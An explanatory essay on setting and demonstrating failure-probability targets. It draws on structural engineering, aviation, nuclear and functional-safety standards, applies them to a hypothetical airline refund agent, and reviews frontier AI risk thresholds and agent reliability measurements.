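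Suppose a structure has ten members, each with a failure probability of one in 10,000, and collapses if any one of them fails. Engineers call this a series system, and its failure probability can be as high as one in 1,000. It is lower if the same overload tends to break several members at once, since those failures then cause only one collapse. In a parallel system, the other members can take over the load when one fails, so the structure can be safer than any of its members.

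Gerussi and Broccardo (2025), in *Structural reliability and redundancy factor for bridge infrastructures*, point out that the Eurocodes set no explicit target for whole structures. A bridge can therefore pass every check on its members and still miss the target as a whole, which they call the "code paradox". They calculated that, to reach a β of 3.3, the members of a three-member system would have to be about 5 percent stronger on average if the system is in series, but could be about 18 percent weaker if it is parallel.

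They also studied standard overpasses on an Italian motorway, in which beams rest on notched supports. If the failure of any one support would bring down the bridge, its members would need to be roughly 11 to 15 percent stronger. These figures are only a rough guide because they depend heavily on how the bridge is assumed to collapse and ignore how loads shift between members.

The American Association of State Highway and Transportation Officials (AASHTO), which publishes US bridge standards, uses a simple correction for redundancy. The factor is 1.05 for members without a backup and 0.95 for highly redundant ones, but AASHTO leaves much to the engineer's judgment.

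### Equal probabilities, unequal failures

A failure probability also counts a slight overload and an enormous one the same way. In *A Severity-Aware Reliability Index for Risk-Informed Structural Design*, Leblouba, Barakat and Awad (2025) simulated two members that each fail about once in 100 cases, with a β of about 2.33. One carries loads from a common extreme-value distribution, and the other carries similar loads with a rare, much heavier one mixed in. When the members failed, the load exceeded the strength by an average of 1.0 units for the first and 2.1 for the second.

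Broccardo and Royset, in *Beyond the Design Point* (2026), propose an index that accounts for how severe failures are. They start with all the failures, then add the nearest misses until the average safety margin of the group is zero. The probability of this larger group gives a lower, more cautious β. Their two example loads have the same failure probability, 2.45 in 10,000, and so the same conventional β of 3.49. The new index is 3.19 for the load with the heavier tail and 3.21 for the other.

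That difference is tiny, so a conventional β sometimes leaves out little. The omission is greatest when rare loads are far beyond the usual range, as in the simulation by Leblouba and colleagues. Even then, the size of an overload is only a rough guide to harm, which also depends on whether the structure gives warning and how many people are inside.

### Baltimore's Key Bridge

Conditions can also change after the designer has finished. The designers of Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge, which opened in 1977, used a 1969 standard that didn't mention ship collisions, according to *Safeguarding Bridges from Vessel Strikes* (2025), by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). They protected the main piers anyway, with crushable fenders and four round barriers in the water, called dolphins.

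In 1980, the Blue Nagoya, a 390-foot container ship, lost its steering and hit one of the main piers. The fender stopped the ship, and the pier suffered only minor damage. Repair crews rebuilt the fender to its original specification.

On 26 March 2024 the Dali lost power, missed the dolphins and hit the same pier. It was 984 feet long and about ten times as heavy as the Blue Nagoya. The bridge collapsed, killing six construction workers. The NTSB report, quoted in The Post Millennial's *Maryland officials failed to conduct risk assessment*, notes that far larger ships had begun to visit Baltimore since 1977, helped by changes such as the 2016 expansion of the Panama Canal.

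Work on a method for estimating this risk began after a ship brought down Florida's Sunshine Skyway Bridge in 1980, and AASHTO published the method in 1991. It uses data on passing ships, the channel, the piers and their protection to estimate how often a collision would make the bridge collapse. The standard requires that frequency to be below one in 10,000 a year, as Transportation Today's *Bridges face likelihood of being struck by ships, study finds* reports.

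After the Key Bridge collapsed, the NTSB applied the method to it and found an annual chance of collapse almost 30 times the limit for critical bridges (NTSB, 2025), or nearly 3 in 1,000. At that rate, the chance of collapse over 50 years would be about one in seven.

The bridge's owner had never made this calculation, and no rule required it. AASHTO recommended it for older bridges in 1991 and again in 2009, but neither AASHTO nor the Federal Highway Administration could compel owners to do it. Inspectors had found the bridge in satisfactory condition in 2021 and 2023, but they were checking for deterioration. That kind of inspection can't show whether ships have become too large for a pier to withstand a collision. The NTSB identified 68 other bridges that predate the 1991 method and lack an assessment based on recent traffic. Its November 2025 final report (NTSB) lists growing ship sizes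 and traffic density in American ports among the safety issues.

### A changing climate

Weather loads change too. STRUCTURE magazine's *Are Target Performance Objectives Consistent with Recent Damage Observations?* calls estimates of weather risk "backward-looking snapshots". It predicts regular increases in the wind speeds that designers must use, as warmer oceans feed stronger tropical storms. Without such updates, new buildings would gradually fall short of the target even if everyone followed the code.

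Code committees mostly respond by revising their maps and design values as records accumulate. On the river Elbe, for example, engineers proposed raising the design flood from 4,000 to 4,545 cubic metres per second because of floods that had already happened in 2002, 2006, 2011 and 2013.

Revisions also do little for existing structures, which owners can generally keep using if they were legal when built. Proske's example is Switzerland, where earthquake rules have been adequate by today's standards only since 2003. The hazard stayed the same while engineers' knowledge changed. Only about 15 percent of the country's 2.5 million structures are adequately designed for earthquakes, and Proske estimates that strengthening the rest would cost tens or hundreds of billions of euros.

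### Why engineers still use the numbers

Despite these gaps, notional probabilities are useful because most design decisions are comparisons. Suppose an engineer makes the member in the earlier example 10 percent stronger, with the same relative scatter. The failure probability falls from about 9 to 1.6 in 10,000 under normal distributions, and from 34 to 11 under lognormal ones. The size of the improvement depends on the assumed distribution, but the stronger member has the lower failure probability under both. An engineer can therefore use the calculation to rank similar designs without knowing their true failure rates.

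The comparison is fair only if the omitted risks are about equal. They may differ when one design uses a new technology that engineers understand less well. Proske notes that French engineers built more than 200 cable bridges within a few years of 1830. Their enthusiasm ended in 1850, when the Basse-Chaîne bridge collapsed and killed more than 200 people. He also cites Norway, where the authorities closed 14 timber bridges as a precaution after one collapsed at Tretten.

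A larger safety factor can absorb small mistakes but does little against large ones. In 2011, part of the roof of the FC Twente football stadium in Enschede collapsed during construction, killing two people. Essential connecting bars weren't in place, and workers had removed temporary bracing. Slightly thicker steel would not have made up for the missing bars, but someone checking the work could have noticed the problem.

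Codes and professional rules therefore rely on people to catch what the calculation omits. A second engineer checks the design, inspectors examine the work on site, and licensing is meant to keep unqualified people from taking responsibility for the work. Ren advises small firms to employ chartered engineers, who have proved their competence, to use peer review as much as they can, and to hire outside experts for critical tasks beyond their knowledge.

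The Dutch data suggest that checks can work. In 84 percent of the confidentially reported cases, no damage had occurred, mostly because someone found the mistake in time. But these reports can't show how many mistakes go unnoticed. In at least 168 of the newspaper cases, physical signs such as cracks appeared before the full damage occurred. Inspectors might have prevented some of these failures, but they would have needed to know which cracks mattered, since many are harmless.

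Terwel and colleagues conclude that the Eurocode's calculations generally produce safe, even conservative structures, but that its quality assurance fails too often. They would like to include human error in the calculations, but reliable probabilities for design and construction mistakes are very hard to obtain. Lawrence (2023), in *As structural engineers, safety must be our highest priority*, writes that confidential reports and legal claims suggest design errors are increasing. Such an increase would not change the codes' calculated failure probabilities, because they leave out human error.

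## What failure target could an AI agent be given, and who would set it?

A failure target for an AI agent, like one for a building, would need to specify a failure, an amount of use and a probability. Aviation, nuclear power and the makers of industrial safety systems have set such targets for complex machines, and their standards are a closer model for agents than building codes. The arithmetic is easy, but it is harder to justify the target and to decide who may set it.

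### Severity classes

Aviation regulators let a system fail more often if the failure does less harm. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the US Federal Aviation Administration's guidance for aircraft makers, sorts failures into five classes.

| Class | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience to passengers | No limit |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | About 1 in 1,000 |
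| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion |

By these definitions, most failures of the refund agent would have no safety effect, so an airline would have to define its own classes by the loss of money, privacy or travel. The next table gives one example, which keeps aviation's factor of 100 between classes and assumes that a single company runs the agent for many airlines and handles a million tasks a day.

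| Class | Example | Target per task | Failures allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | A wrong answer, corrected in time | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 a day |
| Moderate | An excessive refund that the airline can recover | 1 in 100,000 | 10 a day |
| Serious | An exposure of personal data, or a canceled trip that nobody can restore | 1 in 10 million | 37 a year |

A target of one in 10 million allows a serious failure every ten days at this volume. The operator would do better to decide how many serious failures it can accept in a year and derive the target from that number.

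Whoever sets the target also has to decide how many kinds of failure it covers. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives an example from American rocket launches. Regulators once had separate limits of 30 in a million for the risks from debris, toxic gas and blast, and later replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. The new limit allows about the same total risk, because the old limits added up to 90 in a million, even though it is about three times as high as each of them.

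### What other industries count

Aviation's figure of one in a billion goes back to the Concorde. In the 1960s, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and attributed roughly a tenth of them to aircraft systems. Systems could therefore cause at most one severe accident per 10 million flight hours. Checking every hazard against that total was impractical, so the regulators assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share, one per billion flight hours.

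The figure therefore applies to one type of failure on one airplane, and the FAA says it is not a goal for the accident rate. The matching phrase in the rules, "extremely improbable", means that nobody expects the failure during the working life of all airplanes of that type. If 1,000 airplanes each fly 3,000 hours a year for 30 years, they fly 90 million hours in total. Over those hours, a failure with a probability of one in a billion per hour has about a 9 percent chance of happening at least once.

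IEC 61508 is a general standard for industrial safety systems, such as a valve that closes when a pipeline's pressure gets too high. Its first part, the IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), sets separate failure targets for functions that are seldom needed and functions in frequent or constant use. Lundteigen and Rausand's *Concepts and Requirements* sets out the four levels of these targets. At level 2, for example, a seldom needed function must fail less than once in every 100 times it is needed, and a constantly used one less than about once in 100 years.

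These figures count only dangerous failures from random hardware faults. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean* reproduces the standard's reasoning that engineers can generally demonstrate the numbers only for such faults. They have to judge software qualitatively, by how carefully its makers specified, wrote and tested it. The refund agent is almost entirely software, so the standard offers a useful scale but no accepted way to place an agent on it.

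Nuclear regulators set limits on rarer and larger events. *Upper Bounds on Tolerable Uncertainty and Risk* (Zamalloa-Chion, 2025) collects national limits from a report by the OECD's nuclear agency. The United States accepts damage to a reactor's core once in 10,000 reactor-years and a large release of radioactive material once in 100,000. France and Russia set the limit for a large release a hundred times lower. The American limits derive from a health goal that a plant should add less than 0.1 percent to its neighbours' existing risk of death. Koessler and colleagues report that British regulators limit the risk of death directly.

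| Field | Event | Exposure | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation | One type of catastrophic failure | Flight hour | 1 in a billion |
| Functional safety, level 4 | Dangerous hardware failure of one function | Hour | 1 in 100 million |
| Functional safety, level 4 | Failure of one function when needed | Demand | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear power, US | Core damage | Reactor-year | 1 in 10,000 |
| Nuclear power, UK | Death of a member of the public | Plant-year | 1 in 10,000 (unacceptable above this), 1 in a million (broadly acceptable below this) |

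The limits differ less than they appear to. A year has 8,760 hours, so the American limit for core damage is about one in 88 million per hour, close to the strictest hourly limit in functional safety.

### From one failure a year to one action

Suppose the company that runs the refund agent will accept one serious failure a year. At a million tasks a day, the target per task is

$$\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000 \times 365} \approx 2.7 \times 10^{-9},$$

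or about 3 in a billion. If the agent takes 50 actions per task, such as looking up a booking or sending a reply, and each gets an equal share, the target per action is

$$\frac{2.7 \times 10^{-9}}{50} \approx 5.5 \times 10^{-11},$$

or about 5 in 100 billion.

Equal shares waste most of the allowance, though, on actions that only look something up. If just five of the 50 actions could do serious harm, the company could give those five the whole allowance, and each could fail ten times as often, about 5 times in 10 billion. Removing a dangerous tool from the agent also relaxes the target for the dangerous actions that remain.

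The company could also meet its target by adding a separate check on the agent's actions. If the agent attempts a seriously wrong action in one task out of 100,000, it does so ten times a day, or 3,650 times a year. Ordinary software that stops all but one of those 3,650 attempts would be enough. The agent can then be thousands of times less reliable than the service as a whole, provided that the check doesn't rely on the same mistaken information as the agent.

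One failure a year for the whole service is one in 8,760 per hour, which is too frequent even for the lowest level of IEC 61508. If each task takes five minutes and the service uses about 30 million agent-hours a year, the same target is 3 in 100 million per agent-hour, which falls within level 3. Per task it is 3 in a billion, close to aviation's strictest figure. Because all three rates describe the same target, a company could truthfully advertise whichever sounded best.

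Tasks are a better unit than hours for comparing agents, because a faster agent does more work in an hour and so has more chances to do harm. Engineers need targets per action to design the system, but the public has more reason to care about the total number of failures per year.

### One customer and a million tasks a day

A failure target per task can be strict enough for each customer but too weak for the service as a whole. At one serious failure in a million tasks, someone who uses the agent ten times a year would wait 100,000 years for one on average. A company whose agent handles a million tasks a day would average one every day. If its business doubled, it would average two a day, even though the agent would be just as reliable.

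Aviation avoids this problem by defining its strictest probability class over all airplanes of a type combined. An agent's operator would have to do the same, lowering the target per task as the number of tasks grows. This is more urgent for agents because a company can add thousands of copies in a day, while an aircraft maker needs years to enlarge a fleet.

The copies also share a model, so they can all make the same mistake. An average of one failure a year could mean one unlucky customer each year, or a faulty update that harms 1,000 customers on one day every thousand years. Societal risk limits address the same problem for deaths, but regulators set them at very different levels. According to Koessler and colleagues, the accepted yearly probability of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. An agent's operator would need a second target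 for failures that affect many customers at once.

### Calibrating to accepted practice

One failure a year was an arbitrary starting point. Structural engineers based their targets on buildings that people already accepted, and the obvious equivalent for the refund agent is to base its target on the failure rate of staff who do the same job.

If an audit found that staff wrongly cancel one booking in 20,000, an agent with the same error rate would wrongly cancel 50 a day when handling a million requests. Staff who handled as many requests would make the same number of mistakes. But if the agent's low cost leads customers to make far more requests, the total harm rises even though the error rate hasn't.

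Good figures on human error may be hard to get. The FAA considers it infeasible to put probabilities on the errors of flight crews and mechanics, so it asks instead whether people will notice a warning and have time to act on it. An airline could measure common mistakes by checking a sample of its staff's work, but no affordable sample would reveal a failure that occurs a few times in a billion tasks.

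It is also unclear whether customers accept the errors staff make now. They may tolerate them because a supervisor can correct them, and because one clerk's misunderstanding doesn't quickly spread to every other clerk. Earlier agents are an even weaker basis for calibrating the target. Engineers calculated the reliability of common steel beams after decades of service, but an airline may replace the model behind its agent within months. The target is therefore best set below the staff's error rate.

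Most regulators seem to have copied limits from other industries or countries. Koessler and colleagues think this may be why so many of them set the same limit on an individual's risk of death, one in a million a year. Some regulators looked at the risks people take voluntarily, such as driving, and the American nuclear regulator compared nuclear power with coal.

The level of risk people accept depends heavily on the activity. MIRI's *A Reliability Engineer Reviews Frontier AI Research*, by an engineer who used to assess risks at ExxonMobil, puts the highest single risk that a well-run refinery routinely accepts at very roughly a one in 10,000 chance of a death per year. NASA accepts a one in 270 chance of losing the crew on a single mission. Astronauts volunteer knowing the danger, but a passenger who asks about a baggage fee has not agreed to risk losing the whole booking.

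### Weighing costs against benefits

Suppose each serious failure costs the airlines 2,000 dollars in rebooking and compensation, and an extra check costs one cent per task, or 10,000 dollars a day. The check cuts serious failures from one in 100,000 tasks to one in a million. This prevents nine failures and saves 18,000 dollars a day, so the check is worth buying. A second check at the same price cuts the rate by another factor of ten, but it prevents only 0.9 failures a day and saves 1,800 dollars, which is less than it costs.

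A company that counted only these costs would stop after the first check and accept 365 serious failures a year. It would buy the second check only if each failure cost more than about 11,000 dollars. The target therefore depends on whose losses count. An airline may owe a passenger 2,000 dollars for a canceled trip, but if the passenger missed a funeral, the loss may be greater than that.

Few regulators have set limits by systematic cost-benefit analysis. Shipping regulators, an exception, used company revenue to estimate how much benefit aviation produces for each death it causes, then applied that ratio to ships. Koessler and colleagues doubt that this would work for AI, since revenue leaves out benefits such as scientific advances.

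British safety law sets a fixed limit above which a risk is unacceptable regardless of cost. Below that limit, the operator must keep reducing the risk until the cost of further measures would be "grossly disproportionate" to their benefits. For the refund agent, the second check costs more than five times what it saves. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that is grossly disproportionate, and critics call the principle vague.

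### A fixed limit on harm to each person

Engineers can cap each person's yearly risk of death, whatever the protection costs. An agent's operator could cap privacy risk in the same way, for example by deciding that no customer should face more than a one in a million chance per year of having personal data exposed. For a customer who uses the agent twice a year, the target would be a one in 2 million chance of exposure per task.

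Across 365 million tasks, that allows about 180 exposures a year. The limit treats every customer fairly but still permits regular harm, so the operator would also need a cap on the total. The one-in-a-million figure also comes from limits on the risk of death, and nothing about privacy justifies using it here. For an agent that controls machinery or hospital equipment, the existing limits on risk to life would apply more directly.

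The three methods suit different failures. Cost-benefit analysis works for excessive refunds, because the airline bears the loss and can recover the money. Exposed data and lost trips call for fixed limits, because they harm the customer in ways that payment can't fully undo. The staff's error rate is a useful check on both, because customers could reasonably object to an agent that makes more errors than the staff it replaced.

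### Thresholds for the most capable models

Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models, worry about much larger failures, such as a model helping terrorists build a biological weapon or people losing control of it. A *risk threshold* limits the likelihood of a stated harm. Under such a threshold, for example, a developer might be allowed to release a model only if doing so raises the chance of a major cyberattack by no more than a certain number of percentage points. A *capability threshold* is the level of ability at which a model's developer must add safeguards.

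A capability threshold does not specify a probability of harm. Whether a dangerous capability leads to harm also depends on how many people want to misuse it, whether they can get access to the model, and how well society can defend itself. Koessler and colleagues still recommend that companies rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, because companies can test capabilities far more reliably than they can estimate risk. A company would choose an acceptable level of risk, trace the steps by which a capability could lead to harm, and then set the capability threshold at the point where the estimated risk exceeds that level.

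If AI adds to an existing danger, the threshold should limit the absolute increase. Koessler and colleagues point out that a 5 percent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 percent rise in deaths from shark attacks. But the baseline is open to dispute. If each company counts its competitors' models as part of the existing danger, each can call its own contribution small, and all can behave recklessly.

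At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk, but they could define those thresholds by capabilities instead of probabilities. The frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published by June of that year all used capability thresholds, although OpenAI called its own "risk thresholds". Koessler and colleagues found that the companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely that harm was. At least one, Anthropic, planned to consider likelihood later.

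The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the EU's AI Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, these developers must estimate the probability and severity of each large-scale risk, but the estimate may be a phrase such as "unlikely". They must also define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, and may add risk estimates to those tiers. They must leave a safety margin for errors in their tests and for safeguards that fail, and they may release a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. The chapter covers models, not the systems built on them, so it sets no failure target for an agent that handles refunds for an airline.

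Researchers have also tried to adapt probabilistic risk assessment, which nuclear engineers use to estimate the chance of a meltdown. The engineers break an accident into smaller events, such as a failed pump or a valve stuck open, give each a probability and combine them. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) explains that this doesn't transfer directly to AI, because nobody can divide a neural network into parts with known failure rates and the system may fail in ways its designers never listed. In the paper's version, assessors trace how a model's capabilities could lead to harm, place likelihood and severity in broad bands, each perhaps ten times the last, and record the assumptions behind every estimate.

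*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this work after a workshop with 22 experts and found no consensus on the best method. This is a problem for the EU code, which requires "state of the art" risk modelling but doesn't define the term.

| Scheme | Basis for decisions | Does it contain a probability? |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act's trigger for extra duties | Computing power used in training | No |
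| Company frameworks of June 2024 | Capability thresholds | No |
| EU code of practice | Capability tiers, with optional risk estimates | It requires an estimate, which may be in words, but sets no limit |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | Bands of likelihood and severity | Yes, within broad bands, but it sets no limit |
| Koessler and colleagues | Risk thresholds that help set capability thresholds | Yes, but they leave the level open |

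None of these schemes supplies a number that could serve as the refund agent's failure target. Capability thresholds would be little help even in principle, because a model with no dangerous capabilities can still cancel the wrong booking.

### Who chooses the number

Under the EU code, developers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, sees the main safeguard as the requirement to define risk tiers in advance, which stops a developer from loosening them when a profitable model turns out to be too risky. But a developer can still choose a lenient tier at the start.

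Koessler and colleagues think regulators would be the most legitimate choice to set the target, because the public bears the risk. They still want companies to start experimenting with setting targets now, partly because society will take a long time to settle the necessary judgments, such as how to value a life or how cautious to be when little is known. The American nuclear regulator consulted the public before it adopted its safety goals.

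Responsibility for setting the refund agent's failure targets would probably have to be split. The model's developer can't set a target for wrong refunds because it doesn't know which tools an airline will connect to the model. The airline can set that target and has a financial reason to get it right. It has less reason to be strict about harm to its customers, so a privacy or consumer regulator should set the limits for exposed data and lost trips.

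### The missing residual risk

In a December 2025 essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns about superintelligent AI, an engineer complains that AI companies don't disclose how much risk they accept. The views are the engineer's own. In mature industries, managers see the risk if nobody acts, the proposed safety measures, and the *residual risk* that remains after those measures. The engineer knew of no major AI company that had published anything like a concrete estimate of its residual risk.

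The essay contrasts this silence with a 2023 survey of AI experts, whose median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the wording of the question. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Arthur Compton decided to leave the project if the chance that a nuclear bomb would ignite the atmosphere was above 3 in a million. Five percent is about 17,000 times that limit. The engineer guesses that an international ban on superintelligence would cut the risk by a factor of 10 to 100, and that heavy investment in alignment research would cut it by another factor of 10. Starting from 5 percent, the two together would leave a risk of 50 to 500 in a million, still well above Compton's limit.

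The engineer concedes that the comparison is rough. The survey covers the whole field and has no yearly time frame, while a residual risk would normally describe one company's work over a year. The comparison also ignores the benefits of AI. Compton's colleagues could calculate their risk from well-understood physics, but AI researchers have no equivalent theory, so the survey mostly records opinion.

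The case for disclosure doesn't depend on the survey being right. A company that calls its remaining risk acceptable must have some idea of its size, and outsiders need that information to judge the claim. Companies in other industries rarely publish their internal risk estimates either, as the engineer acknowledges, but few of them believe their products could kill everyone.

### Would tiny numbers be false numbers?

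A company that has to show a tiny probability of failure may understate the real one. Zamalloa-Chion wants AI developers to be far more cautious but opposes regulation that asks for "fake low probabilities". Koessler and colleagues agree that risk thresholds would give companies an incentive to understate risk. AI has caused few large accidents, so estimates rest on expert judgment, and a company can choose the experts and the assumptions.

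Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators check the estimates or require companies to use outside assessors. A company could also split a scenario into steps and have different people estimate each one. For a biological attack, the steps might run from the first idea to the release of the weapon. Splitting makes it harder for one person to steer the result, but it can also make the estimate look more precise than it is. If five steps are each guessed to have a probability of one in 100, multiplying them gives one in 10 billion. But if the same skilled group could manage all five, the true figure might be closer to one in 100. Wisakanto and colleagues propose broad bands, which at least make the uncertainty visible.

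A company that releases a model has accepted some level of risk, whether or not it writes that level down. An explicit estimate can be wrong, but it lets critics challenge the assumptions behind it.

The best reply comes from aviation, where regulators have used very small failure probabilities for decades without relying on them alone. The FAA rejects a calculated probability of one in a billion if experience shows that the failure can happen. With narrow exceptions, it doesn't allow any single failure to cause a catastrophe, however low the calculated probability of that failure. For software too complex to test completely, it looks at how rigorously the makers developed and checked it. For some emergency equipment, it requires particular design features instead of a probability target, because evacuations vary too much for anyone to calculate the odds.

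An operator could treat the refund agent the same way. It would set a numerical target for failures frequent enough to measure, such as excessive refunds. For the rarest and worst failures, it would keep the figure of 3 in a billion as a design guide and add a rule that can be enforced without statistics: no single output of the language model may cancel a trip or release personal data without a separate check.

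## How low a failure probability can be shown for an agent?

A laboratory test can show that an agent fails less than once in a few thousand tasks. An operator with a million tasks a day could show a failure rate below about one in 10 million by monitoring live use for a month. Showing that the refund agent meets its target of one serious failure a year, or about 3 in a billion tasks, would take three years, and the operator would probably replace the model before then. Structural engineers have the same problem, so they calculate failure probabilities from measured loads and strengths. Nobody can yet do that for a language model, although an operator can do something similar for the ordinary software around it.

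### Measured reliability

Rabanser and colleagues measured how dependably agents work, separately from how often they succeed. They tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on the airline tasks and GAIA, a set of 165 questions that call for web searches, file handling and several steps of reasoning. Each model attempted each task five times. The researchers also reworded every instruction in five ways, made tools fail with a probability of 20 percent, and changed details such as date formats. After each task, they asked the agent how confident it was.

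They calculated twelve metrics from the results. One of them, outcome consistency, is $(2p-1)^2$ for a task with success rate $p$. A model that always fails scores 1, the same as one that always succeeds, while a model that succeeds four times out of five scores 0.36.

Over the 24 months, accuracy improved much more than reliability, which rose moderately on the airline tasks and hardly at all on GAIA.

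| Property | Newer models compared with older ones |
|---|---|
| Obeying rules on money, privacy and permissions | Markedly fewer violations |
| Confidence calibration | Noticeably better |
| Higher confidence on successes than on failures | Better on airline tasks, flat or worse on GAIA |
| Same result on every attempt | Little improvement |
| Coping with reworded instructions | Modest gains, with large differences between models |
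| Coping with tool faults and changed formats | Most models already did well |

The second and third rows are easy to confuse. A model that reports 80 percent confidence on every task and succeeds on 80 percent of them is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which tasks it failed. An airline that wants the agent to pass doubtful cases to a human needs the ability in the third row.

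Larger models were often less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they have more ways to solve a problem. Results varied between attempts even when the researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the models' outputs, since rounding errors and server load can still change an answer. The study used one software setup for each set of tasks and a language model to detect rule violations, so other setups might give different results.

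### Success rates and task length

In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, an organisation that tests AI models, timed people on tasks in software, cybersecurity and machine learning, then gave the same tasks to AI agents. They measured each model by its 50 percent time horizon, the time people need for tasks that the model completes half the time. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model in the original study, the horizon was 59 minutes at 50 percent success but 15 minutes at 80 percent. Across models, the 80 percent horizon was four to six times shorter than the 50 percent horizon. The researchers had too few tasks to confidently measure horizons at 95 percent.

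Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple way to extrapolate. Suppose an agent's chance of failing in the next minute of human working time, its hazard rate, is the same however far it has got. Its success rate then halves with each additional horizon length, like the amount of a radioactive substance over its half-life:

$$S(t) = 2^{-t/T_{50}}$$

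Here $t$ is the length of the task and $T_{50}$ is the 50 percent horizon. For 99 percent success, $t$ can be at most $T_{50} \times \ln 0.99 / \ln 0.5$, or about a seventieth of $T_{50}$. An agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours would be 99 percent reliable only on tasks of up to about nine minutes.

Some evidence supports the model. One would expect a constant hazard if a task is a chain of steps and any failed step ruins it. Ord found that the resulting curve fitted METR's data about as well as METR's own curve, which has an extra parameter. The model predicts an 80 percent horizon about a third as long as the 50 percent horizon, fairly close to the quarter measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

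The range of four to six times fits less well, and later work went against the model. Hamilton (2026) tried a Weibull curve, which lets the hazard rise or fall as a task gets longer. Its shape parameter is 1 for a constant hazard and below 1 for a falling one. Hamilton found values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for humans. Ord has since accepted that the hazard probably falls, which would mean that agents do better on long tasks than the half-life model predicts, but worse on short ones. The next table shows what each shape would imply for an agent with a ten-hour horizon.

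| Required success rate | Constant hazard | Weibull, shape 0.9 | Weibull, shape 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 3.2 hours | 2.8 hours | 1.5 hours |
| 99% | 9 minutes | 5 minutes | 31 seconds |
| 99.9% | 52 seconds | 25 seconds | 0.7 seconds |

The three curves agree at 50 percent and differ by a factor of almost 80 at 99.9 percent. Structural engineers have the same trouble with the tails of their load distributions.

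The hazard measured across many tasks can fall with task length even if it is constant within each task. Suppose half the tasks of each length have a half-life of one hour and half have a half-life of ten hours. The agent succeeds on 72 percent of one-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, it would succeed on about 4 percent of ten-hour tasks. It actually succeeds on 25 percent, because it still completes half of the tasks with the ten-hour half-life. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that horizon curves like METR's can't rule out even a hazard that rises during a task.

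Zhao's experiments also suggest that the same steps get harder when they are part of a longer task. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, worked through a chain of simple sums, each using the previous result. The first 24 sums were identical in a 24-step and a 48-step version. The model got all 24 right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. For gpt-oss-20b, the success rate on the first 48 steps fell by about 31 percentage points when the task had 96 steps. The longer list of numbers in the prompt seemed to be the largest cause. A developer therefore can't work out the success rate of a whole task by testing each step alone and multiplying the results, since the steps may fail more often in combination.

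Time horizons are also imprecise at 50 percent. *You're gonna need a bigger boat benchmark METR*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the confidence intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 15 months later and was clearly more capable. Most of the original tasks took people eight hours or less, and METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says the organisation needs much longer ones. Longer tasks would improve the 50 percent estimates for the strongest models but wouldn't help with the short, routine tasks where an operator needs very few failures.

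If the refund agent had a ten-hour horizon and its conversations took a human five minutes, its failure rate on these curves would be between 0.6 and 4 percent. The estimate is crude because refunds aren't software projects, but it is at least a million times the target of 3 in a billion. The airline would have to test the agent on refunds to learn whether it is that much better than this estimate.

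### The rule of three

Suppose an agent completes $n$ tasks without a failure. If its true failure probability is $p$ and the tasks are independent, the chance of such a clean record is $(1-p)^n$. The highest $p$ that remains plausible at 95 percent confidence is the one that would produce the record only 5 percent of the time:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

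Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 3,000 tasks without a failure, there is 95 percent confidence that the agent fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks. The next table applies the rule to the example targets for the refund agent, which handles a million tasks a day.

| Failure | Target per task | Failure-free tasks needed | Time at full volume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer, corrected in time | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4 minutes |
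| Excessive refund | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 7 hours |
| Exposed data or lost trip | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 30 days |
| Any serious failure, at one a year | 3 in a billion | 1.1 billion | 3 years |

An agent that just met the last target would have a 5 percent chance of completing the three years without a failure. An agent with a tenth of that failure probability would still fail the test about a quarter of the time. A single failure extends the necessary record from 3 years to about 4.7 years.

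The rule also requires trials to be independent and representative. Repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. Zhao cites an analysis of METR's data in which all of a model's attempts at a task had the same outcome in 83 percent of cases, compared with about 60 percent if the attempts had been independent. The 130 airline runs per model in the Rabanser study covered only 26 tasks. A perfect score would suggest a failure rate below 2 percent if each run counted as a trial, but only below 11 percent if each task did.

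Someone also has to notice the failures. At two minutes per conversation, one person would need about five working years to review 300,000 conversations and 500 years to review 30 million, so an operator would have to let software do most of the reviewing. Missed failures are worse than false alarms, which people can catch by checking the flagged cases. If the software catches half of the failures, the operator needs twice as many clean tasks to show the same failure probability, and if it can't detect one kind of failure, no number of tasks will reveal it.

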